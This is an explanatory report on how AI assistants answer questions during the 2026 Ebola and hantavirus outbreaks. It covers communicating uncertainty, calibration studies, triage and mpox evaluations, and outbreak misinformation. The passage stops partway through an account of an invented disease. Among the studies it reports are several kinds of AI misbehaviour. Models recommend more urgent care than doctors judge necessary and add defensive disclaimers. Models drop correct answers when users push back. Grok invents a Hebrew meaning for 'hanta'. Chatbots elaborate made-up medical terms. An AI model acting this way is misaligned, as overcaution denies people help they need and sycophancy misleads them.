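Health agencies had rules for such answers before AI assistants were widely used. WHO's 2017 guideline, *Communicating Risk in Public Health Emergencies*, recommends that authorities tell the public explicitly what they know and do not know at a given time, including about the measures they recommend. It also advises them to link each message to services people can reach and steps they can take. The American CDC's manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

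Being first often conflicts with being right. The manual recommends speaking early, admitting what is unknown and explaining how the agency is trying to find out. Before the laboratory result for the illness in Mongbwalu, someone following this advice would have said that the cause was still unknown, that tests might identify it within days, and that people should meanwhile avoid touching the sick or the dead without protection, a precaution that did not depend on which virus it was.

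An agency can promise a briefing on Friday, but an assistant usually cannot get back to the user, so it has to tell them where the next figures will appear. For this outbreak, WHO lists daily reports from the Congolese health ministry, weekly reports from its own African office and reports about every two weeks from its headquarters.

Good official reports attach uncertainty to specific claims. In the three weeks to 23 August, the DRC reported 1,782 confirmed cases, 57 fewer than in the previous three weeks. WHO warned that this 3.1% fall was not clear evidence of declining transmission, because late reports and corrections could account for so small a change. In the city of Bunia, deaths had risen by 30% although cases had fallen by 7%. A summary that read "cases are down 3%" would have been accurate but misleading. An assistant that shortens official reports must keep such caveats, even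 if it drops other details.

Naming the assumptions behind a number also helps. When Imperial College London (2026) estimated the size of the outbreak in May, its researchers stated that they had assumed most transmission was in two provinces, estimated how many people travel from there to Uganda, and borrowed the CFR and the time to death from past outbreaks. Any of these could be wrong. But two independent methods pointed to substantial under-detection, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the official count was too low, even though they couldn't be sure by how much.

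### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that telling people a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in it and in its source, though officials sometimes worry that people will stop listening if they hear that experts are unsure. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in all, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact about a subject such as migration or global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and some also saw a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in trust occurred mostly when it was expressed in words. An assistant would therefore do better to give a range than to say that a figure "may not be exact", at least where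 a defensible range exists.

These participants were reading about public affairs, not deciding whether to take a sick child to hospital. Most of them also never learned whether the number had later changed, as numbers usually do in an outbreak. Batteux and colleagues (2022) came closer to that situation in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They showed 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, then gave them information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government fell more among those who had read the certain version. This result is more relevant to a figure like the June CFR, which was likely to change within weeks.

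People may react differently to a machine. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge, participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but more of their final answers were correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Some loss of trust is desirable if the answer may be wrong, so a developer that measured only user trust would have counted this improvement as a failure.

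None of these experiments took place during the 2026 outbreaks, and none followed people through weeks of changing advice from an assistant.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Hedging helps only if the assistant hedges the claims that are uncertain. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

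One common calibration score groups answers by stated confidence and measures the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence for 100 of them and gets 70 right, a gap of 0.2. It states 60% confidence for the other 100 and gets 60 right, so there is no gap. Squaring the gaps, averaging them weighted by group size and taking the square root gives a calibration error of 0.14, where zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

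*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out a flaw in this score. The model in the example got 130 of 200 answers right, or 65%. If it had stated 65% confidence every time, its error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

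Researchers tested three ways of getting a confidence level from a mid-sized open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 difficult factual questions. When they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, it gave near-certain confidence almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. The calibration error was 0.778, and discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.559, barely better than chance. Reading confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to "true" and "false" worked little better. The third method, asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed, cut the calibration error to 0.251 and raised discrimination to 0.825.

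Even the third method gave incoherent results. For some two-step questions, the researchers compared confidence in the answer to the whole question with confidence in the answer to the second step when the first answer was supplied. The second step is easier than the whole question, so confidence in it should never be lower, but it was lower in 31% of cases.

The exact figures may not apply to the assistants most people use. Qwen-30B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the questions were deliberately hard. Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine more models, but with only 200 questions per task. An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* also noted that chatbots answered health questions in a confident tone.

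A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, and this applies to better models too. Matta and colleagues show that a model can score perfectly for calibration on a whole benchmark and badly on one topic within it. Training data on a new outbreak is thin or out of date, so good calibration on general medical questions offers little assurance about questions on the outbreak. Repeated sampling may fail there too, because if all 16 attempts draw on the same outdated web page, they will give the same wrong case count.

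Users also misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how often the answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether an answer was right. So a developer needs a good estimate of the model's confidence and wording that conveys it.

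### The objection that hedging makes answers useless

A frightened person who asks a simple question may get several paragraphs of qualifications and no answer. OpenAI has told reporters that its newer models hedge more, and developers have an incentive to add disclaimers because they are unlikely to be blamed for a warning. If every answer carries the same caution, users learn to ignore it.

Attaching a warning to every answer is like stating 65% confidence every time. It may be right on average, but it does not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. The remedy is to state some facts without hedging. By mid-July 2026, WHO could report without qualification that Bundibugyo virus spreads through direct contact with body fluids, that infected people are not infectious before they have symptoms, and that no approved vaccine existed. An assistant that hedged these facts as heavily as an estimate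 of the case fatality ratio would have made them less useful and no more accurate. The criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded health conversations, penalise needless hedging as well as false confidence.

Advice can also be firm when the facts are uncertain. Whether the disease kills 18% or 48% of patients, someone with a fever who has cared for an Ebola patient should stay away from other people and call a health worker at once. Researchers who study deep uncertainty look for decisions like this, which remain sound under every plausible model. An assistant can give such advice first and then explain what is still unknown, so that people who stop reading early still see the most important part.

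This does not work for every question. Whether to cancel a trip in three months, or how many beds a hospital should prepare, depends on how the outbreak develops. Mwenebitu and colleagues used data to mid-July to build scenarios that ranged from about 2,400 cases to almost 11,000. A single confident number, though easier to use, would probably be wrong. The assistant can still say which developments would change the decision, such as a first case in the region the traveller plans to visit, and where they would be reported.

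## Advising patients and clinicians during an outbreak

Most people who ask an assistant about an outbreak have a decision to make. A passenger home from a cruise wants to know whether it is safe to visit a grandchild, and a doctor wants to know whether to isolate a patient with a fever. An assistant with the latest figures can still give either of them bad advice, because the right answer also depends on facts about the user that it can't find online.

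### What to ask a worried member of the public

When someone with a fever asks whether it could be Ebola, an assistant needs to know where they live and whether they may have been exposed. If they live in Oslo and have had no contact with anyone from an affected area, it almost certainly isn't Ebola. But someone in Bunia who washed a dead relative's body last week needs to keep away from other people and call a health worker at once.

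| What the assistant needs to know | Why it changes the advice |
|---|---|
| Where the user is and has recently been | The virus may be spreading in one district and absent from the next. Phone numbers, rules and testing sites also differ by country. |
| The date of any contact | Ebola symptoms usually start 2 to 21 days after exposure. Contacts of the patients from the MV Hondius had 42 days of follow-up. |
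| The type of contact | Bundibugyo virus spreads through direct contact with body fluids, so nursing a patient is far riskier than passing one in the street. |
| Who is vulnerable | Pregnant women, small children and people with weak immune systems may need medical help sooner, whether they are the user or live with the user. |

An assistant should start with advice that is sound whatever the user's answers are, then ask for the fact that would change that advice most. For a fever, that is usually whether the user has been in an affected area or touched someone who was sick or had died. If the assistant asks all its questions before giving any advice, a frightened person may give up, and a very sick one may be answering questions when they should be getting help.

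Every answer to a person who may have caught the disease should include the warning signs. Ebola disease begins with fever, tiredness, headache and muscle pain, and vomiting and diarrhoea often follow. Malaria, which is common in Ituri, starts much the same way and can also kill without treatment, so an assistant should not let a user there assume that a fever is one or the other. With Andes hantavirus, trouble breathing is the sign that calls for emergency help, and it can get worse very quickly.

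The user also needs to know whom to call before going to a clinic, so that the staff have time to prepare a separate room and put on protective clothing. If there is no hotline or phone signal, the user can stop at the entrance and tell the staff from a distance about the contact.

People with symptoms should avoid infecting the rest of the household while they wait to see a health worker. With Ebola, this means sleeping in a separate room, having only one person bring food, and keeping everyone away from vomit, blood and faeces. Many homes have only one room, so the assistant may have to ask what the household can do.

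A question about travel can concern the danger to the traveller or the danger the traveller poses to others. WHO advises against restricting travel to the countries with Ebola, and a tourist who keeps away from sick people and funerals runs little risk. But someone health workers are monitoring as a contact should not board a plane without asking them first, even if they feel well. An assistant that only looked up WHO's general position would give both people the same answer.

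### Six assistants answer questions about mpox

In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how safely assistants answer questions about mpox, a viral disease that causes skin lesions and spreads mainly through close contact. The researchers, nurses at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, put 52 questions to six assistants with web search switched on.

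A doctor and a nurse collected 168 possible questions from search trends, public forums, patient leaflets and guidelines, then merged and dropped some until 52 remained, covering 12 subjects. The team had a reference answer for each question, based on official guidance. Two outside experts later reviewed all 52 answers and accepted them unchanged.

Between 1 and 26 May 2026, the team asked every assistant each question once, in English, in a new chat with no follow-up. This produced 312 answers. Two doctors and three nurses, who could not see the assistants' names, rated each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of the five rated it unsafe.

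| Assistant | Account | Unsafe answers out of 52 | Median accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Paid | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini (3.0 Deep Think) | Paid | 5 | 4 |
| Copilot (model not disclosed) | Free | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V4-Flash) | Free | 5 | 3 |
| Doubao (Seed-2.0) | Free | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen (3.5) | Free | 7 | 3 |

About one in ten answers (31) were unsafe. The differences in safety between assistants were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy were not. The two most accurate assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, were also the only two with paid accounts, so the study cannot show how their free versions would have compared with the rest.

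The raters then judged the potential harm of the unsafe answers to be minor for five, moderate for 24 and major for two. The largest group, ten answers, contained false information about contaminated surroundings, infection control or how mpox spreads. Six gave unverified information that depended on the user's location or the date, and five made false or exaggerated claims about vaccines. The other ten fell under five smaller themes.

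One of the two most seriously flawed answers said that a mother with suspected mpox could continue to breastfeed directly, without making the necessary conditions and precautions clear. A mother who followed this advice could have had her baby in close contact with her skin before anyone had assessed her. The advice might have been acceptable with those conditions, so an assistant that shortens official advice can make it dangerous by leaving out a clause.

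In another case, which the raters considered moderately harmful, an assistant gave estimates of the outbreak in a particular place without asking which country the user was in. The user could have relied on those estimates when deciding whether to travel, get tested or seek a vaccine.

The answers also made such problems hard for users to notice. Zheng and colleagues scored them on a four-item checklist covering authorship, sources, disclosure and dates, and no assistant had a median score above two. By one common readability formula, the average answer required between 13 and 20 years of schooling, depending on the assistant. Such formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so they are only a rough guide to what a reader would understand.

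The figure of one in ten is uncertain. The researchers chose the questions partly because they were sensitive, so ordinary questions might produce fewer unsafe answers. But an answer that two of the five raters considered unsafe still counted as safe. Each assistant had only one attempt at each question, and another attempt might have brought up different pages. The raters saw the six answers to each question in a fixed order and may have recognised an assistant by its style. They judged potential harm, since no patient acted on the advice. An earlier evaluation by Draelos and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues cite, found that 5% to 13% of 888 answers to patients' questions were unsafe, a range that includes one in ten.

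Mpox is also an easier subject than a novel outbreak. Doctors have treated many thousands of cases since 2022, and the researchers could base their reference answers on established guidelines. Much less settled guidance was available on Bundibugyo virus in the same month.

### From a good answer to a good decision

Even a safe and accurate answer helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, tested this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

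The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying a relevant condition.

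Information got lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users included one in their final answers only about half as often. A model typically suggested about two conditions and left the user to choose, and only about a third of the suggestions were right.

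The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. An assistant could similarly focus on "Uganda" and discuss Ebola at length with a traveller who has malaria.

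These results suggest that an assistant should ask for missing facts instead of waiting for the user to volunteer them, and should end with one clear action. They do not show how today's assistants would perform, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and all three models they tested are now old. The participants were also not sick or frightened, and most of the scenarios involved common conditions. Later models that ask more follow-up questions could recover some of the missing details. But the researchers were unsure whether better models would lead to better decisions, and the simulated patients they tried in place of the participants scored higher than real people did.

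### How urgently to seek care

Newer models have not clearly become better at telling people how soon they need help. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, between January 2025 and January 2026. It used 45 real cases that people had described online when asking whether to see a doctor. Each model assessed each case ten times, choosing between emergency care, a non-urgent doctor's visit and self-care at home. Two doctors had agreed on the right answers.

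The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4.1 nano, 44%. Newer models were not more accurate overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right in 52% of 450 attempts, and in 216 of its 217 errors it recommended more urgent care than the doctors had.

Because 30 of the 45 cases needed a non-urgent visit, a program that always recommended one would have scored 67%. The 22 models averaged about 63%. They did worst on the 13 cases in which people could have stayed at home, and the best model recognised only 48% of these.

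Every model except GPT-5 identified both emergencies every time. GPT-5 missed them in two of 20 attempts without reasoning and three of 20 with reasoning. Two cases are far too few to show how often a model would miss a real emergency.

Too much caution can also do harm in an outbreak. Sending everyone with a cough to hospital fills waiting rooms, where healthy people may catch the disease, and takes staff away from the patients who need them. But the test's three options did not include the right advice for someone who develops a fever after contact with an Ebola patient, which is to isolate and call immediately.

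Kopka and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points by taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers. This corrects for excessive caution in ordinary illness, but it could be deadly for someone who has been in contact with an Ebola patient, because a single answer that understated the urgency would override nine correct ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-5.2, but like Kopka and colleagues, they graded the answers without giving them to users, so neither study shows whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed.

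### What clinicians ask

Clinicians often ask for the case definition, the list of symptoms, exposures and test results that officials use to classify someone as a suspected, probable or confirmed case. Officials revise these definitions as they learn more, so an assistant should give the date and issuing authority of any definition it quotes. It should also explain that officials write case definitions to count patients consistently and decide whom to test. A patient who falls just outside the definition may still have the disease, so a worried doctor should still isolate the patient to protect others on the ward and call the public-health team.

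Doctors need to know which virus a test detects, because one designed for the more common Ebola virus may miss Bundibugyo virus. A negative result from the first days of illness may also need repeating, because the blood may not yet contain enough virus to detect. If someone asks whether a negative test rules out Ebola, the assistant should therefore find out which test was used and when the symptoms began.

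A hospital may not have the protective equipment that the guidance requires. The assistant should ask what is available, look for the national protocol and state clearly what that equipment does not protect against. If it suggests a substitute that no authority has assessed, a nurse may take a risk that they would otherwise have refused.

### Treatments and vaccines for Bundibugyo Ebola

Clinicians also ask about unproven treatments, and an assistant can confuse different stages of evidence when it answers. A regulator may have licensed a product for this disease or only for a related one. Researchers may be testing it in patients, or experts may have recommended a trial that has not started.

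No product was licensed to prevent or treat Bundibugyo virus disease when WHO (2026) published its experts' advice on 28 May. The experts named several promising candidates and recommended using them only in clinical trials. They recommended the same restriction for Ervebo, the only licensed Ebola vaccine. Ervebo protects against the virus once known as Zaire ebolavirus, and the evidence that it also works against other Ebola viruses was limited and inconclusive.

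An assistant relying on its training data could easily get this wrong, because most writing about Ebola vaccines concerns the Zaire virus. It might also recommend a second vaccine, the two-dose Zabdeno/Mvabea regimen. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's bulletin *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*, that regimen lost its European marketing authorisation around the start of the outbreak.

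On 4 November, WHO announced that its experts had recommended adding two vaccines to Tumaini, a trial in the DRC that vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients. The announcement, which allAfrica reprinted as *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026), also describes PARTNERS, the treatment trial that began in July. CEPI, the coalition that funds both vaccines, reports in *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) that the first entered Tumaini on 30 November.

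| Product | What it is | Experts' advice on 28 May | Position on 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ervebo | Vaccine licensed for the Zaire virus | Use only in research | In the Tumaini trial since October |
| rVSV Bundibugyo | Vaccine for this virus | Most promising vaccine, but 7–9 months from a trial | Not one of the two additions to Tumaini |
| ChAdOx1 BDBV | Vaccine for this virus | Needs more animal data, could be ready in 2–3 months | First trial participants vaccinated that day |
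| mRNA-1469 | Vaccine for this virus | Not among the named candidates | Doses in the DRC, expected to join Tumaini soon |
| MBP134 | Antibody treatment | Priority for trials | In the PARTNERS trial |
| Remdesivir | Antiviral drug | Priority for trials, alone or with an antibody | In PARTNERS, alone and with MBP134 |
| Maftivimab | Antibody treatment | Priority for trials | Due to join PARTNERS |
| Obeldesivir | Antiviral tablets for contacts of patients | Priority for trials | In a separate trial |

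An assistant that found only the May advice would name the wrong vaccine as the leading candidate. The experts preferred rVSV Bundibugyo in May, but ChAdOx1 reached the trial first, after six months rather than the two or three they had thought possible. In both May and November, their general advice was that all these products were for use in research.

An assistant advising a doctor in early December should say that no drug or vaccine is approved for this virus. It should add that the PARTNERS trial is testing MBP134, remdesivir and the two together, but nobody yet knows whether they improve survival. It should also recommend giving supportive care and contacting the trial team about enrolling the patient. Assistants should be careful with the word "promising", because the experts used it to mean that a product was worth testing, but a reader could take it to mean that the product probably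 works.

Many hospitals already stock remdesivir for COVID-19, so a doctor in Europe with a single imported Ebola patient could have the drug but no trial to join. The assistant can report the WHO experts' advice and the lack of results, and direct the doctor to the national regulator and specialists who have treated Ebola. It should not present the drug's licence for COVID-19 as evidence that it works against Bundibugyo virus.

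The same facts lead to different advice for members of the public. A tourist who wants a vaccine before flying to Uganda cannot get one that is known to work against this virus. A woman in Bunia whose brother has Ebola may be offered Ervebo through Tumaini. If an assistant shortened the May advice to "Ervebo is not recommended", she might refuse to take part, even though the experts had recommended studying the vaccine this way. She should know that joining is her choice, that nobody yet knows whether the vaccine will protect her, and that she must keep watching for symptoms if she is vaccinated.

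These answers may soon be out of date. WHO expects results from the vaccine trial in early 2027. Results from the treatment trials may come sooner, possibly before the end of December, according to Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks*.

### Evidence on clinicians' use of AI

Researchers know much less about how clinicians use assistants for infectious diseases than the number of products might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published between January 2021 and March 2026 and found that the evidence on language models was still early. It consisted largely of tests on written cases, comparisons with old records and small pilots at single hospitals. Few studies had followed patients to see whether they did better.

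The evidence is stronger for programs that do one narrow job. In one study in the review, five commercial programs were better than radiologists at picking out possible tuberculosis in 23,954 chest X-rays. In a randomised trial, software that predicted antibiotic resistance gave doctors an answer a day earlier, and 11.5% of patients in the software group died within 14 days, compared with 15.1% in the control group. These results do not carry over to a general assistant answering questions about a new virus, because each program worked on one kind of data about diseases that doctors already understood.

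The review also warns about tools that hospitals adopt before anyone outside the company that makes them has checked them. When researchers independently tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it caught only 33% of cases at the setting they examined. An outbreak brings new pathogens and new tests, which Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues note can make such programs less accurate.

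Medical training may not solve the problem that Bean and colleagues found among the public. They cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Doctors may reject a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. In an outbreak, though, the doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as that three other patients from the same village came in overnight.

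None of this research measured clinicians' decisions during a novel outbreak. The review's search ended before the first reports from the MV Hondius and Mongbwalu. The studies of mpox advice, user decisions and urgency all used questions or cases from the public. It is therefore unclear whether assistants have helped or harmed the care of Ebola patients in 2026.

### When a user claims to be a clinician

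An assistant usually cannot check whether a user is a clinician, but there is a good case for believing most users who say they are. A nurse who asks how to take off contaminated gloves needs the steps, and explaining what a virus is or recommending a health professional wastes the nurse's time. Official guidance on such subjects is usually public, so a user who lies about being a clinician gains little that a search would not provide.

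A user's claim to be a clinician should affect how technical and detailed the answer is, but not which treatments the assistant describes as proven. If remdesivir has no results against Bundibugyo virus, that is true whether the user is a professor of medicine or a frightened parent. A medical degree also doesn't mean that someone has experience with Ebola. A dermatologist who has volunteered at a treatment centre may need the basic precautions spelled out, and the assistant can do this briefly without questioning the user's competence.

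A false claim to be a clinician matters more when the user could act on the answer without anyone else's help. Remdesivir is given into a vein, so few people could take it at home. But obeldesivir comes as tablets, and someone who had obtained a supply might pretend to be a doctor to find out what dose to take. The assistant can explain that only the trial team should give the drug, and can provide the team's contact details, which is also the right answer for a real doctor. The assistant should be stricter about professional claims when a request involves altering or characterising the virus, because the possible harm is far greater.

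Some people argue that developers should verify clinicians and give them a separate service. Verification would let an assistant discuss doses and procedures more freely, with less risk of misleading a patient. But it works best where a company can check professional registers online. A nurse at a small health centre in Ituri would probably not qualify for OpenAI's plugin for official health databases. If the public version withheld practical advice on protective equipment from unverified users, it would fail many of the health workers closest to the outbreak.

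## Repeating or correcting false claims about an outbreak

People also ask assistants to check what they have read or heard about an outbreak, and some of it is false. An assistant can spread a falsehood by accepting a wrong assumption in the question, by giving way to a user who insists, or by summarising an inaccurate web page. It can also present a baseless claim and a well-supported one as two sides of an open debate, or write false material on request. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, an assistant that refuses to write a hoax article may still repeat one it finds in a search.

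### Claims that appeared within hours

False claims about both outbreaks of 2026 began circulating almost immediately. On 6 May, within hours of the first headlines about the MV Hondius, a Texas doctor posted that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, "should work" against hantavirus, according to KFF's *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former US congresswoman, shared the post. The next day the doctor offered to sell the drug to followers in Texas without a prescription. Science Feedback's *Hantavirus outbreak reignites COVID misinformation tropes* explains why the theory behind the post fails.

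False claims about Ebola followed the same course. Gounder (2026), in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, collected claims that were already circulating on 17 May, the day WHO published its declaration of an international emergency.

| Claim | What people offered as proof | What is wrong with it | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin treats hantavirus | Laboratory studies in which the drug kept some viral proteins out of the cell's nucleus | Hantavirus copies itself outside the nucleus | KFF, Science Feedback |
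| A COVID-19 vaccine causes hantavirus infection | A Pfizer document that lists the infection | The list covers conditions to watch for in trials, not effects of the vaccine | KFF |
| Somebody planned the hantavirus outbreak | Vaccine research announced in 2024 | Researchers have worked on hantavirus vaccines for decades | KFF |
| Actors staged the Ebola outbreak | A photo of health workers in protective suits near a cameraman without one | The photo appears to show the evacuation of the MV Hondius | Gounder |
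| Baking soda in water stops Ebola | A chain email | No treatment is approved for this virus, and patients need supportive care | Gounder |

Most of these claims were nearly identical to ones researchers had already recorded about COVID-19, mpox and bird flu, so a model's training data probably contains the standard replies. But the replies don't always agree. KFF describes the Pfizer document as a list of conditions that researchers had decided in advance to monitor, so hantavirus could be on it even if nobody in the trials caught it. Science Feedback describes it as a list of medical events that people experienced after vaccination, whatever the cause. RTÉ's *From 'Covid 2.0' to 'crisis actors'*, which draws on the same Reuters fact-check as Science Feedback, supports KFF's version. An assistant that merged the two accounts could wrongly tell a user that vaccinated people had caught hantavirus.

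A claim can also mislead even when its numbers are correct. One post warned that 98% of the participants in a hantavirus vaccine trial had suffered adverse events. Science Feedback traced the figure to an early trial in 48 healthy adults. Most of the events were mild or moderate reactions such as swelling and pain, and none were serious. An assistant that checked only the percentage would have confirmed the post.

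It is hard to tell how much of what people saw was false. In the 48 hours after the first confirmed Ebola reports on 15 May, Gounder found 640 videos about Ebola, with more than 68 million views in total. A search for phrases such as "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cure" found only 50 videos, with 2.6 million views. This is a poor count of false videos, because many misleading videos avoid such phrases and some videos that debunk a cure use them. False claims can do severe harm even when few people see them. During the 2018–2020 outbreak in the DRC, false stories on Facebook and WhatsApp blamed foreigners for the virus, and Gounder writes that these stories contributed to armed attacks on treatment centres.

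### Grok and the word "hanta"

A new claim about hantavirus emerged in May 2026, when users of the social network X began asking its AI assistant, Grok, what "hanta" means in Hebrew. Some of these posts drew millions of views. Grok answered that the word means a scam, fraud, nonsense, a lie or something fake (Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster, 2026, *Staged claims and Israeli hoaxes*). People then used this supposed meaning as evidence that the virus was a hoax or that Israel was behind the outbreak.

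Hebrew has no such word. Ran Porat, a researcher at Monash University in Australia, thought somebody might have misread "kharta", a slang word for nonsense that Hebrew took from Arabic (Summers, 2026, *Hantavirus Hebrew origin story is a viral fraud*). The virus gets its name from the Hantan River in South Korea. Grok later gave much the same explanation and told users its earlier answer had been wrong.

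The question was worded as if "hanta" were a Hebrew word, and Grok accepted this. The topic was also a data void, so a search would have found little except the false posts. Summers found that some posts included screenshots of AI search tools as proof, even though the tools seemed to have merely repeated what people were posting. Grok's correction could not change screenshots that people had already shared. None of these reports shows how often Grok gave the wrong answer, or how many of the people who saw it also saw the correction.

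Grok had made similar mistakes in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a fake video that X users eventually labeled with a correction, called a community note. Grok cited the note 67 times when it told people the video was fake, but in other replies it still said the video appeared to be real. In another case, Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings to be real because CBS News, CNN and others were accurately reporting Iranian strikes, although those reports didn't show that the video was real.

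AI-generated medical images could also mislead an assistant. On 12 May 2026, an Italian news site illustrated a story about a hantavirus contact in Milan with an AI-generated image of a laboratory report from the Luigi Sacco hospital, marked "NEGATIVE". The hospital was real and had admitted the contact, so an assistant asked whether the report was genuine could have confirmed the place, the date and the disease from news stories and still been wrong about the document. Colaneri, Baratelli and colleagues, several of whom work at the hospital, list the flaws that gave the image away in *AI-generated medical realism and hantavirus misinformation* (2026), including incorrect branding and the lack of any patient identifier. The site had labelled the image as AI-generated, but three other articles that week used AI images of positive tests, airport screening and hospital teams without saying so.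 According to Alethea, a company that monitors online manipulation, a TikTok video showed an AI-generated world map with dozens of outbreak clusters when there were still fewer than ten cases.

### Tests on false claims

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of assistants on false claims about either outbreak of 2026. The Grok episode shows that an assistant can make such an error, but not how often this happens or whether other assistants would have made the same one.

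The closest evidence comes from the fact-checkers at Full Fact. Since February 2026, their reporters have written a neutral question about each claim they check and put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most concerned images and videos, and none of those they list concerned hantavirus or Ebola. The 39 errors don't give an error rate without the total number of questions.

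The second round of questions is more useful for outbreaks because it shows how the models answer once a good source exists. Every model that had accepted a fake photo from a Ryanair flight gave a correct answer after the fact-check appeared. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of Earth real, while a third Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to answer correctly. Grok also stopped treating a false quotation attributed to the mayor of New York as real, but then answered that he was not the mayor. A health authority that publishes a correction can therefore expect some assistants to use it within days, but should check their answers.

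In the August test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories from foreign propaganda. A new medical rumour may be harder to debunk, since an assistant may find no rebuttal of it.

### False assumptions and insistent users

Models often build on false details in a question. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave chatbots fictional patient cases that contained made-up medical terms. The chatbots often accepted the terms and described the nonexistent conditions, symptoms or treatments in detail, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors, and Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* presents it as a practical safeguard. A developer can easily add such a warning to an assistant's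 instructions during an outbreak, but it could also lead the assistant to treat true reports of an unfamiliar illness as doubtful.

An assistant may also give the right answer at first and then abandon it when the user objects. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues let ten language models answer a question and then challenged the answer. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. All the models are long out of date, and the tasks were not about outbreaks. But such challenges are common during an outbreak, because a user who has just read ten posts about ivermectin is likely to object when an assistant disagrees with them.

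It would also be a mistake for an assistant never to change its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose an assistant said that 16% of confirmed Ebola patients in the DRC had died, a figure from early June 2026. A user who insisted in mid-July that the figure was 39% would have been right. When a user objects, the assistant should check again and change its answer if it finds new evidence, but not just because the user repeats the claim more forcefully.

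### An invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how text on the web ends up in an assistant's answers. She describes the experiment in Feltman's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team mentioned the condition in blog posts and posted two fake papers about it as preprints, which are papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed.

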